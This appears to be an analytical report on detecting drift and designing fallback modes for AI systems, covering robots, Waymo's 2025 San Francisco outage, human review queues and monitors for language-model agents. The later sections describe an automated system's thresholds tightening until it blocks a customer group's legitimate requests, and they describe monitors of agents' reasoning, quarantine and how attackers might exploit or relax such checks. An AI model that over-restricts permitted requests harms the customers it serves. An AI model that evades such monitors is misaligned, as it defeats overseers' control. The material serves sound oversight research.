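Drift is hard to detect from one car's data. Suppose a model misses one stationary trailer in 1,000, and a new trailer design raises this to three in 1,000, even though every sensor works, the weather is good and the camera image is sharp. A car that meets 20 stationary trailers a week would, on average, drive for months before missing one. In a fleet that meets 10,000 a week, the expected number of weekly misses would rise from 10 to 30, and the manufacturer could detect the increase if it can identify misses, for example from late braking. A drift alarm therefore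 has to combine data from many vehicles, which post-deployment monitoring under the new UN rules could supply.

The United Nations regulation requires continuous self-checks, including checks of the sensors' detection range, which can reveal a sensor that deteriorates with age. But its example is a weak test of reliability, because the system only has to detect at least one object at or beyond its declared range after each start. A sensor that recognises only 60% of vehicles at that distance has a 99% chance of passing after five vehicles have appeared there.

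Manufacturers must also have a process for managing safety over the system's lifetime, and drivers must not be able to activate a system that no longer meets the requirements. A manufacturer that found drift across its fleet could use this rule to block the system entirely. As a milder fallback, it could lower the maximum speed or exclude the affected roads until engineers updated the model.

### Capability limits and recovery attempts in robots

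Even a prompt stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with something, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety. A humanoid that cuts power to its legs on a staircase will fall. The survey suggests that the robot instead move to a lower-risk state, which depends on the task.

It also proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0, with no supporting evidence, to T5, where a system remains trustworthy through controlled changes. Each level applies only to a specified robot, task and environment, and evidence for one configuration may not hold after a significant change. Losing a sensor is such a change, so tests of a robot with two working cameras provide little evidence about its safety with one. Engineers therefore need separate evidence for each degraded mode.

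Each degraded mode should explicitly limit what the system can do. Suppose a warehouse robot loses the camera that guides its gripper while it is holding a ten-kilogram box, but its force sensor still works. The degraded mode could let the robot lower the box at a tenth of its normal speed, but not pick up another one or move near people. Without such limits, the robot might keep working with equipment that engineers had tested only for putting down a box.

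Recovery attempts also need a limit. If the robot drops a box in 5% of attempts to regain its grip, the risk of at least one drop is 14% over three attempts and 40% over ten. The risk may grow faster if each failed attempt leaves the box in a worse position. After two or three failures, the robot should lower the box if it can and call a person.

### Measuring safe operation under drift

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether a robot stays within its permissions, recovers safely and lets people intervene. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would reward a robot for ignoring those limits. The paper uses "runtime drift" to cover drift in a model's data as well as less accurate positioning, unreliable sensors, slower communication and shrinking computing resources.

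Four suggested measures describe how a robot operates under drift: how often it continues within its rules, how long it takes to detect the drift, how often it breaks a rule while impaired, and how often it continues when it should have stopped. A hypothetical test shows why one measure isn't enough. Three robots each complete 100 runs in which their positioning becomes less accurate. Each robot should continue at half speed in the 70 runs where the error stays below ten centimetres and stop in the other 30.

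| Robot | Correctly continues at half speed, out of 70 | Continues at full speed when it should slow down, out of 70 | Continues when it should stop, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always stops | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, ignores the drift | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| C, uses the fallback level | 63 | 0 | 2 |

Robot A never breaks a rule but is useless whenever its positioning deteriorates. Robot B may deliver the most parcels, so a benchmark based on completed tasks could rank it first. Robot C stops unnecessarily in seven runs and continues when it should stop in two. Whether those two errors are acceptable depends on what the robot could hit.

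To evaluate recovery, Qin and colleagues propose counting unsafe attempts and rule violations caused by the recovery itself. They also suggest checking whether the robot escalates to the right level and solves local problems without disrupting other robots. Measures of human control include the time between a call for help and an intervention. On a motorway, this measure would show how many drivers respond before the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. For the delivery van, it would show how long the road stays blocked before an operator intervenes.

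These measures depend on the rules the test designers choose. If the designers allow too much positioning error, a robot can score perfectly and still collide with a shelf. Qin and colleagues developed the benchmark as part of their own research programme on robot software, and they note that the underlying designs have not yet completed peer review.

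## Waymo and the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses were affected. Many traffic lights went dark in an area where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars. Like the parcel van in the cage study, these cars can call on remote staff. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but sometimes a car sends staff a request to confirm that it can cross and waits for the answer. That evening, requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

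### From the first dark signals to the suspension

Waymo (2026) described the evening of the outage in answers to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's version, based on fire, police and emergency records. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) adds the text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's chief executive.

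| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
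| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and starts to park or recall its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stalled cars than at any other time that day |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear |

Waymo says its cars coped for about five hours before the backlog built up, and that it suspended service 55 minutes later. The streets didn't clear immediately, presumably because empty cars still had to cross dark traffic signals to reach a depot.

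### Cars, stops and phone calls

In its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the outage, Waymo stressed how many dark traffic signals its cars had crossed. Other figures emerged at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, which CBS News covered in *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* and the county transport authority, SFCTA, summarised.

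| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 7,000 | Dark signals crossed | Waymo |
| 829 | Waymo cars in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more in that area | Waymo |
| 63 | Cars stopped in intersections, or cars that people had to retrieve | CBS News, SFCTA |
| About 70 | Remote staff on duty at any time for the global fleet | CBS News |
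| 31 | Calls by city dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
| 53 minutes | One of these calls, mostly spent on hold | SFMTA |

The 829 cars made 1,593 stops, almost two each on average, so SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis counts stops, not cars. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA says people had to retrieve 63 cars manually, while CBS News describes those cars as stopped in intersections. SFCTA's version fits the other data better, because Waymo reported that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves at most 63. Some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way, so nobody outside Waymo knows how many blocked an intersection, or for how long. Hatlestad (2026) noted that November, in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, that Waymo still redacts the length of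 stoppages in its reports to the state.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The agency believes these counts are too low because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

### Competing explanations

Waymo blames the backlog of confirmation requests. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. CBS News reports instead that the 5G network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulators had required one.

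In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggested three possible explanations before Waymo published its own: the cars may have lost wireless contact, they may have rejected the advice they received as unsafe, or Waymo may have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

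A general loss of contact doesn't fit well with Waymo's data. The requests that surged at 5 p.m. must have reached the staff, and most of the stopped cars later drove on. Lost connections may still have held up some cars, and Waymo didn't mention the mobile network when it answered the CPUC about the causes. Poor queue management is compatible with Waymo's account. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, calls the event an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

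Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to first responders on the hotline. The hotline therefore failed while stalled cars were blocking emergency vehicles. It had also failed on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

### One cause, many requests

Each request for help was reasonable on its own, because a short wait does little harm and crossing at the wrong moment can cause a crash. But the arrangement works only if cars ask for help at different times. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each of the 70 remote staff.

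Suppose each of 829 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, independently of the others. Staff then receive an average of about eight requests a minute, and more than 17 in only about two minutes out of a thousand, so a team that can answer 17 a minute seems more than large enough. If a power outage raises every car's chance to 10%, the average rises to 83 a minute. The cars still follow the same cautious rule, but their requests no longer average out because the outage affects all the cars at once.

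As an example with invented rates, suppose 80 requests arrive each minute and 70 staff each answer one a minute. The queue grows by ten requests a minute and reaches 600 after an hour. A car that joins it then waits about nine minutes (600/70), although the staff can handle seven-eighths of the demand.

This simple queue model does not account for the fact that a waiting car sends no new requests. If all 80 requests a minute come from the 829 cars, each moving car sends one about every ten minutes. Requests fall as more cars stop, and demand matches capacity once 104 cars are standing still, each for about a minute and a half. But if staff need two minutes per answer because the junctions are chaotic, demand matches capacity only when 466 cars are stopped, with a wait of 13 minutes. This calculation still ignores requests from other cities, random peaks, and the traffic jams that stopped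 cars create, which can lead to more requests.

### Changes at Waymo and later incidents

Waymo told the CPUC that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. In the simple queue, acting after five minutes instead of 55 would leave 50 requests waiting instead of 550 and cut the wait from about eight minutes to less than one. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars there don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals, according to Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo also promised first responders a line that stays open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

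A smaller outage in July 2026 left nearly 7,000 customers without power. Waymo paused its San Francisco service and resumed it after an hour, according to headlines collected in PULSE's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026). Pausing the fleet keeps the request queue short, but it doesn't show whether the cars can now cross intersections with dark signals without help.

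Other shared causes still stop many cars at once. Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock on 4 July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*), and Lurie raised the matter with the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). In November, heavy rain flooded some streets, a problem that an update telling cars about power cuts does not address. Waymo cars blocked intersections again, and the company paused its service in the city (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

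The CPUC and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) both said soon after the December outage that they were looking into it, but neither appears to have published any findings by late November 2026. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. In a ruling, the CPUC (2026) told companies that objected to answering its questions publicly to file redacted versions, and Waymo disclosed its figures on 30 January. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November for a different reason, which was that its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

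### A model of drift and overloaded reviewers

A lender or hospital that sends more cases to people after a drift alarm can run into the same problem as Waymo. *Operating Imperfect AI* models the conflict between the need for more review and a limited number of reviewers. Tasks arrive at random, and the AI gives each a risk score s between 0 and 1. The system then either lets the AI decide or queues the task for human review.

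If the AI decides, the expected cost of an error is c(s, θ), which rises with the score and with the severity of drift, θ. A human review has a fixed cost, c_h, and also makes later tasks wait. Let V(q, θ) be the lowest achievable future cost when q tasks are waiting or under review. The system should pass a task to a person if

c(s, θ) ≥ c_h + V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ).

The difference V(q + 1, θ) − V(q, θ) is the penalty for adding one more task to the queue. It grows as the queue gets longer, so the score needed for human review rises and the AI decides more tasks. Drift increases the penalty for errors, which lowers the required score.

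In the paper's simulation, a review costs 2, and an error costs 50s² on average in normal operation and 100s² under drift. The next table applies the rule to these costs and to the paper's distribution of risk scores. The two queue costs are invented and, for simplicity, do not change under drift.

| Cost of one more task in the queue | Review threshold, normal | Share reviewed | Review threshold, drift | Share reviewed |
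|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.14 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 23% | 0.28 | 46% |

When a drift alert arrives, for example from the PSI, the system should switch to the lower thresholds immediately, because retraining takes days. But drift also lengthens the queue, which pushes the thresholds up. The paper proves that drift never raises the thresholds on balance if it adds at least as much to the error cost of every task as to the cost of a place in the queue. The paper's simulation probably doesn't meet this condition, because drift adds almost nothing to the error cost of tasks with scores near zero. The lower thresholds in the simulation are therefore a numerical result that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

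### The capacity boundary

No choice of thresholds can make up for too few reviewers. Let λ_min(θ) be the number of tasks per minute that people must review in drift state θ to keep the AI's errors within a set tolerance, and π_θ the share of time spent in that state. With m reviewers who each complete μ tasks a minute, the system can be both safe and stable in the long run if

Σ π_θ λ_min(θ) < mμ.

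If the left side is larger than the right, either the queue grows without limit or the AI decides tasks it should have passed on.

The boundary uses a long-run average, which can hide a dangerous peak. Suppose reviewers can handle at most six tasks a minute. They receive four a minute in normal operation and nine under drift, which occurs 20% of the time. The average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5, which is within capacity. If drift lasts five minutes at a time, as it does on average in the paper's simulation, the queue grows by 15 tasks. If drift lasts an hour and normal operation lasts four, the average is the same, but the queue grows by 180 tasks. The last of these waits half an hour, and clearing the backlog takes 90 minutes after drift ends.

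The model also assumes that tasks arrive independently and that drift changes only how serious errors are, but in San Francisco the number of requests jumped. And it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes or tire, which is least plausible during a long surge.

### Simulation results

The simulation covers 10,000 minutes of content moderation, with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers. It compares three policies.

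| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Thresholds that depend on the queue | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Thresholds that depend on the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

In the paper, the third policy costs 55% less than the fixed threshold. Almost all of this reduction comes from responding to the queue. Responding to drift as well lowers the cost by only another 3.5%, though it cuts severe errors by nearly half.

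The comparison with the fixed threshold is also doubtful. According to the text, this policy builds up massive queues, but the table shows an average of 0.22 tasks, including those under review, so the five reviewers were idle more than 95% of the time. With a fixed threshold of 0.3, about 4.2 tasks a minute would go to reviewers, and the total cost, using the paper's stated costs, would be about 23 a minute: 8.4 for reviews, 2.2 for waiting and 12.5 for errors. If the published costs are also per minute, that is lower than the cost of all three policies, including the supposedly optimal one. Either the researchers tuned the fixed threshold badly, or the simulation used different settings from those in the text. The paper also gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 tasks a minute each can handle only six.

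### Review capacity for a fallback level

An operator can calculate the staff for a fallback level before it is needed. If N cases arrive per week, the level sends a share r to people, each review takes t hours, and a reviewer has H hours a week, then the number of reviewers is

N · r · t / (H · u),

where u is the share of their time that the operator plans to fill. It should be below 1, because a team without slack falls behind after any random peak.

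Suppose the invented lender receives 7,500 applications a week, a review takes 15 minutes, and each loan officer has 30 hours a week for reviews, of which the lender plans to use 80%. If level 2 refers 40% of applications to officers, the lender needs 32 officers. Level 3 refers all applications, so the lender needs 79. With 32 officers, the backlog at level 3 would grow by 3,660 applications a week even if they worked all 30 hours. The lender would do better to go straight to the fixed rule at level 4 or to take in fewer applications.

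For a temporary surge, the operator can let some cases wait. If a cases arrive per unit of time for a period D, and staff can handle c, the backlog at the end is (a − c)D and takes (a − c)D/c to clear. Keeping the longest wait below w therefore requires

c ≥ aD / (D + w).

A lender that expects level 3 to last four weeks and lets applicants wait one extra week needs capacity for 6,000 of the 7,500 weekly applications, a reduction of 20%. For cars, the same formula gives almost no reduction. With 80 requests a minute for an hour and a maximum wait of one minute, staff must be able to answer 79 a minute. Because cars stopped in intersections can't wait as long as loan applications can, a robotaxi company must either staff for the peak or reduce the number of requests.

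### More autonomy or more remote staff

Riggs argues for fewer requests because he thinks less human interference would make the cars safer. A car that handles dark signals alone doesn't need an available staff member or a working phone network, and it copes equally well however many others face the same problem. Waymo's cars made more than 7,000 crossings at dark signals, which suggests they can usually do this, although staff confirmed an unknown number of those crossings. Waymo hasn't reported how often staff told a car not to proceed, which would show how much safety the confirmations added.

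Waymo's other failures are a reason for caution about giving the cars more autonomy, because in several of them the cars drove into hazards they should have avoided. Engadget reports that a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and that, after a software update, another drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. The freeway ban followed similar errors at construction zones. More autonomy is therefore easiest to justify for a specific situation that the company has tested, such as a dark traffic signal in a marked blackout region.

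Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), she rejects the idea that the outage was exceptional: "California loses power all the time." Remote operators can also handle situations that no software update anticipated. But most of the extra remote staff would have little to do on ordinary days, and they couldn't help if an earthquake brought down the phone network.

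Neither approach settles what a car does while it waits. According to Smith, a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify as level 4 automation, which requires a car to reach a safe state without a person's help. A car that hasn't received an answer after, say, 30 seconds could cross carefully or pull over, as in a minimal risk manoeuvre. This time limit would keep a slow answer from blocking the road, at least where there is room to pull over.

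Waymo also needs more remote staff as its fleet grows. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, puts the fleet at more than 4,000 cars. Keeping 36 cars per staff member would now take about 110 people instead of 70, and that ratio already left too few staff in December 2025. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, and joint exercises with city agencies to test them. Koopman suggests mock disaster drills at Waymo's own test sites. A drill in which hundreds of cars send help requests at once, first with a working phone network and then without one, would show how far the company can rely on its remote staff.

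## Drift monitors for language-model agents

An unreliable language-model agent can be harder to notice than a stalled robotaxi because it may keep producing plausible text. A language model is an AI system that generates text. An agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment system, and reads the results before choosing the next step. The invented lender could use one to read applicants' documents, look up their employers and write a recommendation for a loan officer.

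Agents are harder to monitor than scorecards. Their outputs are text, so two correct answers can differ in every word. The model usually belongs to an outside provider, and Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) warn in *Recursive Governance* that an agent a bank validated yesterday may run on different weights today without any change by the bank. An agent's actions also affect its later inputs, so if it looks up the wrong employer in step two, every later step starts from that mistake.

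Stable outputs can also hide a change, because a PSI on an agent's decisions stays at zero if its approval rate does not move. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but for different reasons, which an attacker could exploit.

### Agreement among repeated answers

The lender can run the agent several times on the same case and compare the answers. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, defines agreement as the share of k runs that give the most common answer:

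s = maxₐ (1/k) Σᵢ 1[fᵢ = a],

where fᵢ is the answer from run i. Suppose the agent has to find an applicant's annual income, and ten runs give these answers.

| Answer | Runs |
|---|---|
| $42,000 | 4 |
| 42k a year | 3 |
| $36,000 | 2 |
| $48,500 | 1 |

If the lender compares the answers word for word, agreement is 0.4. But the first two answers mean the same thing, so agreement in meaning is 0.7. If the lender refers every case with agreement below 0.6 to a loan officer, it will refer this one only if it compares the answers word for word.

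Entropy over meanings also takes the minority answers into account. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs that give each distinct meaning, and it equals 1.16 here. If the other three runs had each given a different income, agreement would still be 0.7, but entropy would rise to 1.36. The lender needs a reliable way to decide which answers mean the same thing. A second language model can do this, but it also makes mistakes.

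Ten runs give only a rough estimate of agreement. For k runs, Mehta derives a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) around the measured agreement, which at 95% confidence is 0.43 for ten runs and still 0.30 for twenty. Low agreement on one application indicates only that the case is doubtful. To look for drift, the lender has to average agreement over many applications and compare the average with that of an earlier period. A fall from 0.85 to 0.75 over 500 applications could mean that the model has changed, a tool has failed or the applications have become harder.

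### Tests of agreement

Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset whose questions require facts from several passages. When a model used at most two different sequences of actions across its ten runs of a question, 82% to 87% of its answers were correct, depending on the model. When it used four or more, 41% to 65% were correct. The table shows how well the best signal for each model identified wrong answers. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

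| Model | Wrong answers overall | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of wrong answers detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8% | 72.1% | 54.4% | 0.775 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 0.714 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 35.5% | 56.4% | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 23.9% | 63.6% | 0.619 |

For Claude, an alarm was hardly better at finding a wrong answer than picking one at random, since 18.5% of all its answers were wrong. After Mehta controlled for question difficulty, consistency was no longer linked to correctness for Claude and was only weakly linked for GPT-5 and Llama. Mehta also chose the best signal for each model after seeing the results, which inflates the reported performance for all four. Still, in a smaller comparison of three models, repeated runs worked better than asking the model how confident it was, which gave AUROC values between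 0.48 and 0.55.

An agent can also be set to answer only when three runs agree and to pass the other cases to a person. This raised accuracy to between 87% and 88% for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, but it took three times as much computation and left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%. Gemini's best signal was the number of different action sequences, so a monitor that compared only its final answers would have missed most of the useful information.

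Repeated runs, like separate models, can agree on a wrong answer. In Mehta's study, 61% of Claude's errors occurred on tasks that it handled consistently, compared with 25% of Llama's. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports that on 21 of 94 questions, the agent was right in at most 20% of runs, yet gave the same answer in at least 60%. Some of these apparent errors come from crude scoring. Mehta estimates that about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong on hard questions were correct but in a different form, such as a name without its middle part.

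Both studies repeated tasks under unchanged conditions, so they show how well agreement identifies doubtful answers, but not whether a fall in average agreement would reveal drift.

### Tool use and fixed test prompts

An operator can compare the tools an agent calls instead of the text it writes. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 simulated office tasks. The similarity of two runs is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other and n is the length of the longer sequence. If one run looks up a contact, checks the calendar, creates an event and sends an email, and another skips the calendar, the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

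When average similarity was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Part of this link follows from the scoring, because Yagubyan counted a run as wrong if it left out a required tool, and leaving out a tool in some runs also makes the runs less similar. The final texts matched exactly in fewer than 5% of cases, even when the tools were identical, so exact text comparison was useless as a signal.

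Yagubyan calls differences in the details passed to tools, such as dates and search terms, benign because they did not predict errors, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from 19 simulated tasks. For example, an agent could call the right tool but pay $4,800 instead of $480. Checking only the first two tool calls, which Yagubyan suggests is enough, would miss the 40% of differences that first appeared later.

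An operator can detect change over time by comparing the current mix of tool calls with a reference mix. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the first of the two sums that make up the PSI, with base-2 logarithms. Suppose a bank's agent normally makes 70% balance queries, 20% transfers and 10% account changes. If the mix moves to 50%, 35% and 15%, the divergence is 0.128 bits, above the threshold of 0.085 in one of the paper's examples. Like the PSI, the divergence can rise for a harmless reason, such as customers making more transfers before a holiday.

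Fixed test prompts remove that ambiguity. The operator reruns a set of tasks with known answers every week or after each update. Because the tasks stay the same, any change in the results must come from the model, its instructions, its tools or chance. Suppose the agent solves 180 of 200 tasks one week and 166 the next. If 20 tasks went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that bad about 0.5% of the time. Unlike the PSI, fixed prompts cannot detect that customers have started to ask for something new. Their known answers can also go out of date, for example when they depend on this year's tax rates.

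### Two stages in "Recursive Governance"

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the agent's written reasoning, the intermediate steps that a language model produces before it acts. A separate model converts each run's reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Before deployment, the bank collects at least 500 runs for its riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. Staff check at least 10% of them, and the average vector, g, becomes the reference. In operation, the monitor averages the vectors of recent runs, 100 in the simulation, and compares the result, p, with the reference:

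D = 1 − (g · p) / (|g| |p|)

D is zero if both averages point in the same direction, and it grows as the angle between them widens.

The bank sets the threshold, δ, from a false-positive budget, which is the share of monitoring periods in which it accepts a false alarm. For a high-risk agent, the bank draws random samples of 500 and 100 runs from the validation data, both with replacement, and calculates D between the two samples' averages. It repeats this 1,000 times. With a budget of 5%, δ is the 95th percentile of the 1,000 values of D.

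The sample sizes in this calculation must match those in operation. If a bank instead splits the 500 validation runs into two halves and compares them, the threshold will be too low. Without drift, the average D, like the PSI, is roughly proportional to 1/N + 1/M, which is 0.008 for two halves of 250 but 0.012 for samples of 500 and 100. In the simulation, a healthy high-risk agent exceeded the threshold from the halves about 90% of the time.

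A breach leads to one of two responses.

| Status | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Soft flag | D between δ and 1.5δ | The agent keeps working while a person reviews a random sample of its recent reasoning |
| Hard flag | D above 1.5δ, or a soft flag that lasts longer than a set number of days | The system quarantines the agent and blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly |

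A quarantined agent returns only after it passes the full set of validation tests again. The two stages consider both the size and persistence of drift, as a practical trigger should. But the soft flag doesn't restrict the agent, so a moderately drifted agent can keep making credit decisions until the review ends.

The budgets are 5% for the riskiest agents, 1% for the middle tier and 10% for the lowest. In the paper's example of 17 agents, this adds up to almost one false soft flag per monitoring period, mostly from the least risky agents. The bank needs enough reviewers to handle these false alarms as well as real drift.

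When a provider releases a new version of the model, the system suspends every affected agent without waiting for D to rise. The bank must then build a new reference and repeat the validation. This is sensible because the old reference no longer describes normal reasoning. But if all 17 agents use the same model, one release stops them all on the same day, much as one power outage stopped hundreds of Waymo's cars.

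### Results of the simulation

Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated the 17 agents with random vectors instead of a language model. They made one high-risk agent fail its validation test, and the system blocked the six agents that depended on it, including one that also received data from a healthy agent. The other ten kept working. The drift monitor hard-flagged all seven failed or blocked agents, with D between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, and none of the healthy ten.

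The clean separation is weak evidence. The researchers had added a large drift to those seven agents, so the monitor only had to detect an obvious change. If the thresholds work as intended, the chance that none of the ten healthy agents gets a soft flag in a single round is about 55%, so one round without false alarms does little to confirm the false alarm rate.

The random vectors may also understate how often healthy agents are quarantined. They vary independently in 128 dimensions, so D hardly fluctuates without drift, and a healthy agent almost never exceeds 1.5δ. Real reasoning may vary mainly with a few factors, such as customer type or document length. If it varied in only five independent directions, a healthy agent with a 5% budget would exceed 1.5δ in about one period in 200. A bank that checks many agents daily would then often shut down a working agent and everything that depends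 on it.

A simulation without a language model also can't show whether decisions get worse when written reasoning shifts. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. They recommend using the monitor in addition to checks on outputs.

### Recovery in 3% of detected cases

Quarantine stops an agent until people have checked it. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested whether an agent can instead recover by itself. Its approach comes from the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. The filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual one, and uses the difference, called the innovation, to correct its estimate. Large innovations over several steps suggest that the filter has lost track of the object.

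Or's agent searches for evidence on HotpotQA questions over 30 steps. A vector represents its current understanding of the task, and the innovation measures how far each retrieved passage is from that vector. The drift score averages the squared and rescaled innovation over the last three steps. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 95th percentile from normal runs. It counts the agent as recovered when the score falls below 85% of that threshold, a form of hysteresis.

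From step five onward, Or made the search tool answer a query from a different question, so it returned genuine but irrelevant passages. After an alarm, a controller could use a fallback for the search tool, reduce the weight of new evidence, or move the agent back towards an earlier state. The table shows the results for different combinations of these actions. Each full set of tests had 120 episodes.

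| Version of the agent | Episodes with an alarm | Recovery after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 7% | 0% |
| All three actions | 79% | 3% |
| Without return to an earlier state | 100% | 11% |
| Without reduced weight for new evidence | 100% | 19% |
| Without tool fallback | 78% | 0% |

With all three actions, about 95 episodes triggered an alarm and only about three recovered. The alarm came an average of almost eight steps after the fault, and the recoveries took another four steps.

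Recovery became more frequent when Or removed either of two actions meant to help. The measure of recovery probably explains this. The drift score falls when the agent's understanding matches the retrieved passages, so if the passages are wrong, an agent can lower its score by abandoning its original task and following them. An agent that keeps to its task keeps a high score and counts as unrecovered. In Or's experiments, the agent without a controller drifted towards the wrong topic, while the controlled agent stayed closer to its task even when it failed to recover. The 3% figure may therefore understate what the controller achieved, and the 19% may include agents that settled on the wrong topic.

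The alarm rates are also puzzling. In the published algorithm, the controller does nothing until the first alarm, so all versions should raise that alarm equally often under the same fault. The experiment covers only one type of task, and Or did not optimise the agent to answer the questions correctly.

The results are still a reason not to make automatic recovery the last fallback level. No agent recovered without the tool fallback, because internal corrections can't replace missing evidence. An operator should therefore limit the recovery attempt, for example to eight steps, and if it fails, stop the agent and hand the task to a person. The operator should also block irreversible actions as soon as the alarm goes off. Restoring an earlier state doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment, and in this experiment the agent had typically worked with wrong evidence for several steps before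 anyone could know.

### Thresholds that feed on their own blocks

Marín and Chaudhary propose a system that tightens its own thresholds as risk grows. It allows an action x only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε.

S measures how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour. U stands for drift in outcomes and tool calls, SB for unequal treatment of customer groups, RG for risks that appear only across a sequence of actions, and ε for a safety margin. A control program can tighten thresholds or, as a last resort, stop the agent. It can never loosen thresholds, because otherwise an attacker could provoke a series of false alarms until the system relaxed its limits.

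The proposal warns of a feedback loop in such systems. A customer group with little data gets stricter thresholds, so the system blocks more of its requests. It counts those blocks as further anomalies, which seem to justify the strict thresholds. Suppose a system normally blocks 5% of requests and tightens the threshold for any group in which it blocks more than 10%. A group with 20 requests a week has a 7.5% chance of three or more blocks by luck. Its threshold then tightens, the system blocks more of its requests the following week, and the threshold tightens again, although the customers haven't changed. In a group with 2,000 requests a week, chance would almost never start this loop.

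The rule against loosening protects the system from attackers but makes such a loop harder to undo. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the control program can't correct excessive restriction. Either a person has to correct it, or a separate learning procedure has to adjust the thresholds slowly. An operator can weaken the loop by having staff review a random sample of blocked requests and counting only confirmed problems as anomalies.

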